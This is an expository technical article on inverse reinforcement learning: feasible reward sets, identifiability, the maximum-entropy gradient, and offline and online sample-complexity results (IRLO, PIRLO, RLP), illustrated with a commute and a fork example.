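# Online and Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning

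## What the learner may observe in each setting

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to collect a high total reward. Someone must first supply the reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes an expert's behavior, assumes that the expert seeks a high total reward, and infers which reward function the expert could be following. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by demonstration, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing. IRL is useful in practice because a reward function can be hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for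 driving well, with exact weights for factors such as speed, following distance and lane changes.

What a learner can infer depends on what it may observe. In offline IRL, it has a fixed dataset and no further access to the environment or the expert. In online IRL, it acts in the environment while it learns, and in some versions it can also query the expert. In streaming IRL, it updates its reward estimate as observations arrive, whether or not it can influence them.

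### A drive home

A driver goes home from the office every evening, either over a toll bridge or along a valley road. The valley road always takes 30 minutes. The bridge is jammed on half of all evenings and takes 50 minutes then, but only 20 otherwise. The driver learns whether it is jammed only after paying the toll.

In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the driver is in some state (at the office, on the clear bridge, on the jammed bridge, or on the valley road) and picks an action. The dynamics are the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. One evening is an episode with two decisions, choosing a road and then driving on, so the horizon H is 2. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

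Suppose the reward is −1 for every ten minutes on the road and −2 for the toll. The value of a state, written V, is the total reward the driver can expect from there onward under a given policy. The valley road is worth −3, and the bridge is worth −2 − (½ × 2) − (½ × 5) = −5.5. The advantage of an action is the gain from taking it once instead of following the policy. For a driver who always uses the valley road, the bridge therefore has an advantage of −2.5. A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage.

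The visitation distribution describes how often a policy reaches each state and action. For example, a driver who tosses a coin at the office to choose a route ends up on the valley road half the time, on the clear bridge a quarter of the time, and on the jammed bridge a quarter of the time. The policy's return, or expected total reward, is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies.

In an IRL problem, the learner is not given the reward. It has the dynamics, or some way of estimating them, and the behavior of an expert who always takes the valley road. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions under which the expert policy is optimal. For example, if the reward has only two weights, θ₁ for every ten minutes and θ₂ for a toll, a valley evening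 earns 3θ₁ and a bridge evening earns 3.5θ₁ + θ₂ on average. The expert is then optimal exactly when 0.5θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 0. The weights that satisfy this condition fill half of the plane, and they include those of a driver who minds only the toll, one who minds only the time, and one who enjoys long drives but hates tolls more.

With fixed data, it matters how the feasible set is defined. Metelli and colleagues require the expert policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) requires only that the expert's return from the start equal the best possible return. If the jammed bridge had an exit, a valley driver's data would not show whether he would use it, and only the looser definition can be applied without knowing that. *Reward Compatibility* also replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far the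 expert's return under a candidate reward falls below the best possible return. If the bridge jammed on only one evening in five, it would take 26 minutes on average. Under a reward of −1 per ten minutes and nothing for tolls, the valley driver's return would then be 0.4 below the optimum, so that reward would be close to feasible but outside the set.

### Why one expert never identifies a unique reward

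Ng and Russell considered an endless task, in which a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards, and attached rewards to states. Write R for the list of state rewards, Pₑ for the table of transition probabilities when the expert chooses the actions, and Pₐ for the table when the agent takes action a everywhere. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γPₑV, which solves to V = (I − γPₑ)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The reward for being in a state arrives whatever the agent does next, so actions differ only in the value of the states they lead to. The expert policy is therefore optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

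(Pₑ − Pₐ)(I − γPₑ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

On average, the expert's action leads to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) states the theorem in this form.

Each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so the feasible rewards fill a region with flat sides. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a small grid of white and shaded cells with γ = 0.9. The inequalities reduce to two, which require the weight on white cells to be at most zero and the weight on shaded cells to be at most 2.539 times the white weight. This means the penalty for shaded cells must be at least two and a half times the penalty for white ones, and the expert's behavior sets no upper limit on the shaded penalty.

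Setting R to zero satisfies every inequality, whatever the expert does, because every behavior is then optimal. Ruling out the zero reward requires assuming more about the expert. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes one such assumption, that the expert gives some probability to every optimal action, so an action the expert never takes must be worse. Even then, the learner cannot determine the reward's scale or offset. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all state rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change behavior in any environment. They treat the difference between rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) as a choice of units.

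Potential shaping is harder to dismiss. It assigns each state an arbitrary number, called a potential, and adds to the reward for each action the expected potential of the next state minus that of the present one. Here γ = 1, as on the commute, and the potential is zero once the episode is over. Over an episode the additions cancel on average, except for the potential of the starting state, which affects every policy equally. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies, a result that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends to other changes of reward.

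Suppose the jammed bridge has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero. Choosing the bridge then adds 5 to the reward on average, since there is a one-in-two chance of a jam, and driving on through the jam subtracts 10. The bridge is still worth −5.5, and the driver still takes the valley road. If the city widens the bridge so that it never jams, the bridge is worth −4 under the original reward, against −3 for the valley road. But the shaped reward table still adds 5 for choosing the bridge, which raises the bridge's value to +1, so an agent trained on that table would pay the toll every evening.

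For episodes with a fixed horizon, Metelli and colleagues use an explicit formula for the feasible set. At each step h, a feasible reward has the form

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] − Aₕ(s, a) × 1{the expert never takes a in s at step h},

where E averages over the next state s′, and the last factor is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. Any numbers V (zero after the last step) and any non-negative numbers A give a reward under which the expert is optimal. The V terms are potential shaping with the sign reversed. The A terms are penalties of unknown size on the actions that the expert avoids. How often the expert chooses among the remaining actions makes no difference here; all of them must be optimal.

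An imperfect expert reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. Many IRL methods assume that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, or entropy, so better actions are more likely but every action is possible. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a closed form for this case, in which the reward equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for the action, plus a shaping term with one free number per state and time step. The unknown penalties no longer appear. A driver who takes the valley road on 65 evenings in 100 reveals that it is better by about log(65/35), or 0.62, provided the driver errs in the assumed way.

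Even then the shaping term remains. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that perfect knowledge of such a policy in one environment does not determine the reward. Demonstrations for the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine it up to a constant. Amin and Singh similarly show that when experts optimize perfectly, a learner free to design the dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover any non-constant reward, up to units.

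### Three meanings of "online"

The word "online" covers three kinds of access, and a learner can have any of them without the others.

A learner may act in the environment, for example by driving the roads itself to find out how often a bridge jams. The online algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues explores in this way, while the expert's demonstrations stay fixed.

A learner may query the expert, for instance by asking what the driver would do on the jammed bridge. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) study a setting they call online, in which the learner both explores and asks for the expert's actions.

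A streaming learner updates its estimate as data arrive. For example, a phone app may revise its estimate after each trip but does not choose the route. The usual performance measure for such a learner is regret, its accumulated loss relative to a fixed benchmark.

"Online" also has other meanings in this literature. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a stored set of taxi routes with an "online" gradient method, where the word describes the optimizer. For language models, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use "online" IRL for training that includes responses newly generated by the model. The environment is deterministic because each new word extends the text, so generating these responses takes computation but gives the learner no information about unknown dynamics.

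In the offline setting that Zhao and colleagues analyze, a behavior policy produces the states in the log and the expert supplies the actions. The behavior policy may be the expert's own or someone else's. For example, the log may hold trips made by the expert's colleague, with a note at each junction of what the expert would have done.

The learner's access to the dynamics is thus separate from its access to the expert. The learner may know the dynamics fully, as with a road map. It may instead have a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action, so it can start on the jammed bridge. In live episodes, it has to start at the office every evening and drive to the bridge.

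| Access to the dynamics | Fixed demonstrations | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Stored trips and a full map (Ziebart and colleagues) | The learner chooses where to watch the expert (Amin and Singh, with whole environments to choose from) |
| Generative model | Stored trips and a simulator that starts anywhere | The simulator also returns the expert's action in any state (Metelli and colleagues) |
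| Live episodes | Stored trips, plus driving from the office (Lazzati and colleagues, online version) | Driving from the office and asking for the expert's action (Zhao and colleagues, online version) |
| Log | Stored records only (Zhao and colleagues and Lazzati and colleagues, offline versions) | No driving, but questions to the expert |

An offline learner has only a fixed dataset, so it depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represents the states and actions that some policy would visit. Offline algorithms often use pessimism, which means lowering their estimates where data is scarce. An online learner can interact with the environment and use reward-free exploration to collect data good enough to plan for any reward function.

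### The maximum-entropy gradient

The most common way of choosing one reward from the many feasible ones starts with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s, a). Let μ(π) be the average feature totals per episode under policy π, which depend on the environment as well as the policy. The return of π is then θ·μ(π). The log supplies the expert's average, μ̂.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a constrained problem: among all policies that match the expert's feature averages, find the one with the highest causal entropy, the summed randomness of its action choices. The multipliers that enforce the match turn out to be the reward weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting loss, here with the entropy weight set to 1, as

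L(θ) = max over π of [θ·μ(π) + entropy(π)] − θ·μ̂.

Call the maximizing policy π(θ); it is the policy that is optimal for the current reward, entropy bonus included. A small change in θ also changes π(θ), but that has no first-order effect on the maximum, because π(θ) already sits at the top. What remains is the direct effect of θ, so the slope of the loss is μ(π(θ)) − μ̂. Stepping downhill with step size η gives the update

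θ ← θ + η × [μ̂ − μ(π(θ))].

The bracketed term is the expert's feature average minus the feature average of the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Ziebart and colleagues had derived the same difference from the likelihood of whole paths, where a path's probability is proportional to exp(θ·features). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the loss is convex, so descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

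Causal entropy matters when transitions are random. Ordinary entropy over whole trips also includes the uncertainty of the traffic, so maximizing it favors actions with uncertain outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer explain. With all weights at zero, the driver would take the bridge on two evenings in three under ordinary entropy, because a bridge trip can turn out in two ways, but on one in two under causal entropy.

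The learner can compute μ̂ by averaging over the log and needs the environment only for μ(π(θ)). To compute μ(π(θ)), it must plan under the current weights and then work out how often the resulting policy would reach each state. When the dynamics are known, Ziebart and colleagues do this in two passes, one backward from the end of the trip to get action probabilities and one forward from the start to get visitation frequencies. Otherwise, the learner must estimate μ(π(θ)) from a simulator, live episodes or the transitions in the log. Behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, skips this step but recovers no reward.

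Here is one update on the commute, with time in tens of minutes. The expert always takes the valley road, so μ̂ = (3 units of time, 0 tolls). Both weights start at zero, so the learner takes each road half the time and averages (3 + 3.5)/2 = 3.25 units of time and 0.5 tolls. Subtracting these averages from the expert's gives (−0.25, −0.5), which become the new weights with a step size of 1. The valley road is now worth −0.75 and the bridge −1.375, and this gap of 0.625 makes the updated policy take the valley road about 65% of the time. Further steps raise the figure toward 100% without reaching it. Because this driver never varies, the weights would grow forever unless one caps their size, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do in their analysis.

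Now suppose the learner estimates that the bridge jams on one evening in five. The log is the same, but the coin-tossing policy now averages 2.8 units of time, and the update becomes (+0.2, −0.5). The weight on time has changed sign, so the learner infers that the driver prefers long drives. More evenings of the same demonstrations would never correct this, because the expert never takes the bridge and the correction requires data from trips over it.

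Metelli and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When rewards can depend only on the state, they construct two environments whose feasible sets stay a fixed distance apart, no matter how close their transition probabilities get. When the reward can vary freely with state, action and time step, small errors in the dynamics cause only small errors in the feasible set, as long as the learner knows which actions the expert takes.

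### Recovering, matching and transferring

After the update, the weights were (−0.25, −0.5). Weights of (−1.25, 0), for a driver who cares only about time, and (0, −0.625), for one who cares only about the toll, produce the same 65%. How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for.

Any of the three is enough to match the expert's return. Abbeel and Ng prove that if a policy's feature averages lie within ε of the expert's, then its return lies within ε of the expert's under every weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one. Their algorithm returns such a policy, but they state that it does not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

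Recovering the reward is a harder goal, but the right one for someone who wants to know why the driver avoids the bridge. Observing one expert in one environment isn't enough to identify a single reward, so Zhao and colleagues aim to recover the formula for the whole feasible set. They require the estimated reward to be accurate for every choice of V and A.

Rewards that match the same observed behavior can predict different behavior when the dynamics change. With the weights that count only time, the driver takes the widened bridge, which never jams, on 78% of evenings. With the weights that count only the toll, the share stays at 35%. Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for transferred rewards, but only when the new environment is similar enough to the old one. If the learner can watch the same driver for a while after the bridge is widened, the share of evenings spent on the bridge gives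 a second equation for the two weights. Together with the first equation, it determines both weights, similar to Cao and colleagues' result.

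## Theorems on fixed datasets

An expert at a fork always goes left, to a state with reward 0.5. Going right leads with probability p to a good state with reward 1, and otherwise to an empty state with reward 0. Turning itself earns no reward. The episode has two steps, turning and then collecting the reward, so H is 2. A right turn earns p on average, so the expert is optimal under this reward only if p is at most 0.5. A log of the expert's trips, however long, contains only left turns and gives no evidence about p, so a learner cannot tell from it whether the reward is feasible.

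For some rewards, p does not affect whether the expert is optimal. The expert is optimal for every p if going right has reward −1 and every other action has reward 0, and for no p if the reward for going right is 1 instead. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *Offline Inverse RL* that anyone who has seen the expert's actions can construct at least one feasible reward by assigning −1 to every action the expert avoids and 0 to the rest.

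Lazzati and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper, using a similar fork, that a better algorithm would not help with the original reward. The expert and the behavior policy always take the same action, and the action they avoid leads to a rewarding state in one environment and an unrewarding state in another, so both environments produce identical logs. For one particular reward, the expert is optimal in one environment and falls short of the best return by 1 in the other. Any estimate of that shortfall must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, no matter how long the log is.

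### Smaller and larger feasible sets

Lazzati and colleagues therefore have the offline learner estimate two sets of rewards instead of the true feasible set. They consider every transition model that agrees with the true one on the actions the behavior policy takes. The smaller set contains the rewards that are feasible under all of these models, and the larger set contains those that are feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no learnable set bounds it more tightly from inside or outside. If the behavior policy tries every action in every state, only the true model remains and the two sets are equal.

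In the fork example, when the dataset contains only the expert's trips, the reward that gives −1 for going right belongs to the smaller set, and the reward that gives 1 for going right belongs to neither set. The original reward, which gives 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three states, belongs only to the larger set because it is feasible for some values of p but not others. Here "feasible" has its looser meaning, which concerns only the expert's return from the start.

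When the log contains only expert trips, the smaller set can leave out rewards under which the expert's choice is optimal. Suppose the left state has reward 1, going right has an immediate reward of 0.1, and the good and empty states have reward 0. Going left is then better by 0.9 for every p. But the log contains no right turns, so the data do not rule out that a right turn also leads to the left state. In that case going right would earn 1.1, compared with 1 for going left, so the smaller set excludes this reward.

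Lazzati and colleagues prove that this happens generally with a deterministic expert. Every reward function in the smaller set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. They call the result a "bitter lesson", because such a reward function cannot describe someone who gives up a little now for more later, and learning it is not very different from behavior cloning. Their later framework, reward compatibility, readmits some of the missing reward functions by tolerating a small shortfall in the expert's return. The restriction goes away if the learner knows where the alternative leads and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

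For this reason they work with two datasets. The expert's log records what the expert does, and a log from a more exploratory behavior policy records what other actions lead to. Their theorems require the behavior policy to take the expert's action with positive probability in every state the expert visits, which is always true if the two policies are the same. They keep the logs separate mostly to simplify the proofs. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that pooling all the transitions might well work better in practice.

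Their algorithms use the behavior log only as a source of transitions. If whoever produced the log shares the expert's goals, the logged actions are also evidence about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses this evidence. It defines a feasible set for several suboptimal demonstrators and proves that the set shrinks as demonstrations are added.

### IRLO and PIRLO

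Now suppose the behavior log contains 20 right turns, 6 of which reached the good state. The estimate of p is 6/20, or 0.3, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/20) ≈ 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any p and any sample size, gives a more cautious margin of 0.30 at 95% confidence, so the interval for p runs from 0 to 0.60. The original reward is feasible at p = 0.3, but not at every p in this interval. If the estimate stayed at 0.3, it would take 47 right turns to bring the top of the interval below 0.5.

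IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) uses the expert's log to identify which states the expert reaches and which action the expert takes in each. One observation per state is enough because the expert is deterministic. IRLO uses the behavior log to identify which actions appear in each state and to estimate their transition probabilities from observed frequencies. It then computes the smaller and larger sets as if these estimates were exact, without using the interval.

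Both sets contain infinitely many rewards, so in practice the algorithm checks one candidate at a time. It works backward from the last step and computes an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action. Where the log has no data on an action, the upper bound assumes that the action leads to the best possible next state and the lower bound assumes the worst.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that IRLO's two sets come within ε of the correct ones, with high probability, once the behavior log has roughly

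H³ × Z × Sₘₐₓ / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithms. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the behavior policy can reach, and Sₘₐₓ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. The distance between two rewards is an average, weighted by the behavior policy's visits, where there is data, and a maximum where there is none. Lazzati and colleagues then divide it by the size of the larger reward. The distance between two sets is the furthest that a reward in either one can be from the nearest reward in the other.

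The log must also be long enough to include every combination that the behavior policy can reach. If that policy goes right on one trip in ten and p is 0.3, it reaches the good state on 3% of trips, and the learner needs about 100 trips to be 95% sure of seeing that state at least once. The expert's log has to meet only this kind of requirement, so the size it needs does not depend on ε, and at the fork a single expert trip is enough.

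IRLO gives no guarantee about individual rewards. With the estimate of 0.3 for p, it puts the original reward in the smaller set, which is supposed to contain only feasible rewards. This is a mistake if p is really 0.55.

PIRLO, the pessimistic version, avoids this kind of mistake by considering every transition model that lies within a confidence margin of the estimates. It admits a reward to the smaller set only if the reward is feasible under all of these models, and drops a reward from the larger set only if it is feasible under none of them. To run faster, the algorithm is slightly more cautious than this. When it compares the expert's action with an alternative, it lets each side of the comparison use its own transition model. It also discards any model in which left turns lead anywhere but the left state, because they have only led there in the expert's log.

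The table gives results for the rewards discussed so far. The PIRLO results use the Hoeffding margin of 0.30 instead of the algorithm's own formula.

| Reward at the fork | Unlimited expert trips only | IRLO with 20 right turns | PIRLO with 20 right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going right costs 1 | Both sets | Both sets | Both sets |
| Left, good and empty states pay 0.5, 1 and 0 | Larger set only | Both sets | Larger set only |
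| Left state pays 1, going right pays 0.1 | Larger set only | Both sets | Both sets |
| Going right pays 1 | Neither set | Neither set | Neither set |

With high probability, PIRLO's smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains all of them, whatever the size of the log. Lazzati and colleagues call this property inclusion monotonicity. Every reward in the smaller set then makes the expert exactly optimal, and a user can check a reward produced by another IRL algorithm by seeing which of PIRLO's sets contain it. An empty smaller set and an all-inclusive larger set would satisfy the property trivially, so they prove it together with an accuracy guarantee like IRLO's. Their bound on the number of episodes has an extra term, which grows with H⁶/ε² and with the rarity of the expert's actions in the behavior log. They prove no lower bounds, so it is unclear whether the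 H⁶ is necessary.

### Reward Learning with Pessimism

Zhao and colleagues also use pessimism, but they apply it to the values in the reward table rather than to membership in a set. For each logged state, the expert either gives the action they would take or says whether they might take the logged action.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), first estimates the transition probabilities from the dataset. For each state, action and time step, it divides the number of arrivals in each next state by the number of times the action was taken. For the right turn, this gives 0.3 for the good state and 0.7 for the empty one.

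It then lists the actions that the expert takes in each state, however rarely. If the feedback consists of sampled actions, the list may omit a rare one, so the general theorem assumes that every action the expert uses in a state has a probability of at least some Δ. This assumption is unnecessary if the feedback consists of yes-or-no answers.

The third step is to compute a penalty for each state, action and time step:

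b = C × min{ √(L × v / n) + H × L / n + (ε/H) × (1 + √(L/n)), H }.

Here n is the number of times the log contains the action in that state at that step (or 1 if it never does), and v is the estimated variance of the next state's value. L collects logarithmic factors, and C is a constant. Without L, the square root at the start is the standard error of the estimated next-state value, which is 0.10 for the right turn. The term with H/n covers samples whose variance is too low by chance. For example, if 20 right turns all ended in the empty state, the estimated variance would be zero, although p might well be 0.1. The term with ε/H is needed because the proof uses a finite grid of value functions to represent all of them.

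Finally, RLP puts these estimates into the explicit formula for feasible rewards and subtracts the penalty:

r̂ₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Ê[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] − Aₕ(s, a) × 1{a is not on the expert's list for s at step h} − bₕ(s, a).

The hats mark estimates. V and A remain free, so the output is a recipe for rewards and not a single reward.

At the fork, let V be 0.5 at the start and 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three states, and let A be 0.2 for the right turn. The true formula then gives the right turn a reward of 0.5 − p − 0.2, or 0.3 − p. With the estimate of 0.3 in place of p and no penalty, the result is zero, which is exactly the original reward. With a penalty of 0.3, the size of the Hoeffding margin, going right costs 0.3. (The theoretical constants would make the penalty larger, and there are small penalties on the other entries too, which the calculations below leave out.)

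### Error and safe planning

To measure the error of an estimated reward, Zhao and colleagues choose an evaluation policy π and compare the values that π has under the two rewards:

dπ(r, r̂) = max over h of E[ |Vπₕ(s; r) − Vπₕ(s; r̂)| ],

where E averages over the states that π reaches at step h. The error of the whole recipe is the largest value of dπ over all the choices of V and A that the learner cares about. If π always goes left, a wrong reward for going right does not count at all. If π always goes right and p is 0.55, the true reward for the turn is −0.25, the estimate is −0.3, and the error is 0.05.

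A small error in the estimated reward does not guarantee safe planning. Suppose p is 0.55 and the learner omits the penalty. A log with 6 or fewer successes in 20 then occurs about 2% of the time. The estimated reward for turning right is zero when it should be −0.25. An agent that plans with this estimate in the real environment calculates that going right is worth 0.55 and going left 0.5, so it goes right. Under the true reward, it gets only −0.25 + 0.55 = 0.3 and loses 0.2, even though the estimate had zero error for a policy that always goes left. With the penalty, going right appears to be worth only 0.25, so the agent goes left.

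The general argument assumes that the estimated reward never exceeds the true reward, and that the estimate's error is at most ε for a policy π that is optimal under the true reward. An agent then finds a policy whose return under the estimate is within ε′ of the best possible.

1. The agent's true return is at least its estimated return, because no estimated reward is too high.
2. The agent's estimated return is at least the estimated return of π, less ε′.
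3. The estimated return of π is at least its true return, less ε.

So the agent loses at most ε + ε′. If π is only nearly optimal, the bound of Zhao and colleagues adds twice π's shortfall. The argument needs the estimated reward to be accurate only along the path of π, even though the agent may end up anywhere. Underestimating the reward elsewhere does no harm because it can at worst keep the agent away, but overestimating it can attract the agent to a place where the log has no data. The agent must still plan or learn in the true environment, because the theorem does not justify planning with the estimated transitions.

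### Coverage and concentrability

The size of the penalty depends on how often the relevant actions occur in the log, so the bounds must include some measure of coverage. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the policy to be learned as the fundamental difficulties of offline reinforcement learning, where the rewards are already in the data. Both difficulties also arise in offline IRL.

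Zhao and colleagues use a concentrability coefficient in an average form. C* is a number that satisfies

(1/HS) × Σ [ d_eval(s, a, h) / d_b(s, a, h) ] ≤ C*,

where S is the number of states and the sum runs over all states, actions and time steps. The numerator is the evaluation policy's visitation distribution, and the denominator is the behavior policy's. A ratio of 0/0 counts as zero.

The fork has four states and two steps, so HS is 8. If the evaluation policy always goes right and the behavior policy does so on one trip in ten, the ratio is 10 for each of the right turn, the good state and the empty state, and the left-hand side is 30/8 = 3.75. If the behavior policy goes right on one trip in a hundred, the left-hand side is 37.5, and if it never goes right, the left-hand side is infinite. Much work on offline reinforcement learning instead bounds the largest ratio, which is 10 in the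 first case and 100 in the second. Bounding the average is more lenient, because a few badly covered actions matter less when the rest of the log is good, but it still requires every ratio to be finite.

It helps that these ratios compare visits to states and not whole trajectories. As Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, importance sampling evaluates a policy by reweighting complete episodes, so it multiplies the ratios for all the steps. In their example, a task has one state and two actions. If the logged actions were chosen by coin toss and the policy being evaluated always takes the same action, the ratio is 2 at each step. Over 20 steps the product is about a million, but the visitation ratio is still 2. Jiang and Xie also note that even the ratio for one step can be infinite if the behavior policy is not random enough, and experts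 are often not random at all.

Another approach to offline IRL depends on coverage in much the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities and selects a single reward by fixing a reference policy's average reward in each state. The bound on the reward error grows with coefficients that compare the expert's actions with the reference policy's, and the logged states with those the reference policy would visit in the long run. In the fork example, the coverage assumption would fail if the reference policy chose left and right with equal probability, because the expert never goes right.

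### How many episodes

For any evaluation policy with coefficient C*, Zhao and colleagues prove that RLP has an error of at most ε, and never overestimates a reward, with high probability once the log has on the order of

H⁴ × S × C* × log N / ε²

episodes. The expression leaves out logarithmic factors and a term that grows only as 1/ε. N is the number of value functions it takes to approximate, within ε/H, every V the learner cares about. For a handful of candidates log N is small. For all possible V it is at most about S, again up to logarithms, and the bound becomes H⁴S²C*/ε².

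The 1/ε² factor is typical of estimating an average. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating p to within 0.05 at the fork takes 738 right turns, so a behavior policy that goes right on one trip in ten needs about 7,400 trips. Zhao and colleagues observe that, apart from log N, their rate resembles the known rates for offline reinforcement learning with a given reward, and they conclude that IRL is no harder than that in this setting. The conclusion is fair if log N is set aside, but log N can add a factor of S because the guarantee must hold for every V at once.

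If the evaluation policy is the expert's own and the rewards are at most 1 in size, one factor of H disappears and the theorem holds without Δ. When the log contains only expert trajectories, Zhao and colleagues set C* to 1 and get H³ × S × log N / ε². C* = 1 is large enough for a deterministic expert, since each state visited at a given step contributes a single ratio of 1. At the fork, 0.25 would be enough. If the expert mixes several actions, each contributes a ratio of 1, so the average can exceed 1.

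They also prove a lower bound. For the full range of V and A, some problems require at least on the order of

H² × S × C* × min(S, number of actions) / ε²

episodes, whatever the algorithm. The dependence on C* and on ε is therefore unavoidable. If there are at least as many actions as states, the upper and lower bounds differ only by H² and logarithms. Most problems have more states than actions, and then the gap is wider. With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, the upper bound is 2,000 times the lower one, before constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues attribute the minimum in the formula to technicalities in their construction and leave open whether S could replace it.

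Lazzati and colleagues object that RLP requires too much of the behavior policy. Suppose the log at the fork has 1,000 right turns and 2 left turns, and the expert's feedback is always "left", so the expert's choice is certain. RLP's penalty shrinks with the number of tries, so it penalizes the left turn far more heavily than the right turn, and an agent trained on the estimated reward may go right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because C* is large here and the guarantee is therefore weak. PIRLO would still correctly report that penalizing right turns makes the expert optimal. However, RLP has a bound on what an agent loses by planning with its output, and a lower bound that shows how much of the data requirement is inherent.

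All of these theorems except the one with the reference policy treat the environment as a finite table of states and actions. In 2025 Lazzati and colleagues left the offline problem in large state spaces open, because their notion of coverage does not extend to them. That problem may be difficult because, according to Jiang and Xie, realizability is often sufficient in supervised learning but often not enough in reinforcement learning.

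### Policies that leave the expert's states

The bound for pure expert data is the most attractive of these, because expert trajectories are often the only data available. It covers error only in the states the expert visits and under the expert's policy, so it does not extend to the value of behaving differently. By the three-step argument above, an agent that plans with the estimated reward in the same environment will do nearly as well as the expert.

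A log of expert trips contains no right turns at the fork, so turning right receives the full penalty, C × H = 2C. With the same V and A as before, the estimated reward for turning right is 0.3 − 2C, and the true reward is 0.3 − p. For a policy that always turns right, the error is 2C − p, and more expert trips will not reduce it.

This matters when the expert's choice is unavailable. Suppose the fork has a third road, which the expert also avoids, and the left road closes. Both remaining roads carry the full penalty, and the log has no data on where either leads. Their estimated rewards differ only through A, which the learner was free to choose, so the estimate gives no basis for preferring one, although one may be far better under the expert's true reward. A log that included both roads would make C* finite for policies that use them. In the online setting, Zhao and colleagues' Reward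 Learning with Exploration collects such data itself.

Another approach is to assume that the learner already knows the dynamics, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do for rewards that are linear in known features, with an entropy bonus. They prove that the squared error in the reward weights, scaled in each direction by the curvature of the loss, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. The proof doesn't assume that the expert visits every state. The curvature is small where a change in the weights barely alters the policy's behavior, so an estimate can have a small scaled error and still be wrong about weights that would decide what the expert does on a different set of roads.

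## Theorems on exploring the environment

A learner that can drive the roads itself can make the 738 right turns needed at the fork in 738 trips, instead of depending on how often they occur in someone else's log. Deciding where to collect data is harder when there are many states, because the learner does not know in advance how to reach them. Most of the theory of online IRL is about this problem.

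### Sampling from a simulator

A generative model makes the problem easier because the learner can sample from any state and action without having to reach that state first. Metelli and colleagues analyze uniform sampling, the simplest way to use such a model. In each round, the learner requests one next state for every combination of state, action and time step, then updates its estimated transition probabilities and computes an error margin for each combination. After n samples, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and it is wider early in the episode, when more reward is still to come. The learner stops when every margin is below ε.

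With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward function in the true feasible set then has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε everywhere, and vice versa. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithms, the number of samples is at most

H³SA × (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Metelli and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so in the worst case a cleverer choice of questions cannot help much. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy from the start. All of these samples go toward learning the dynamics.

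The proof of the lower bound combines two kinds of hard problem. In the first, one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state, and the learner has to find that action. The number of samples needed grows with log(1/δ). In the second, an action can lead to any of about S next states, and makes each slightly more or less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S, and telling them apart takes a number of samples proportional to S.

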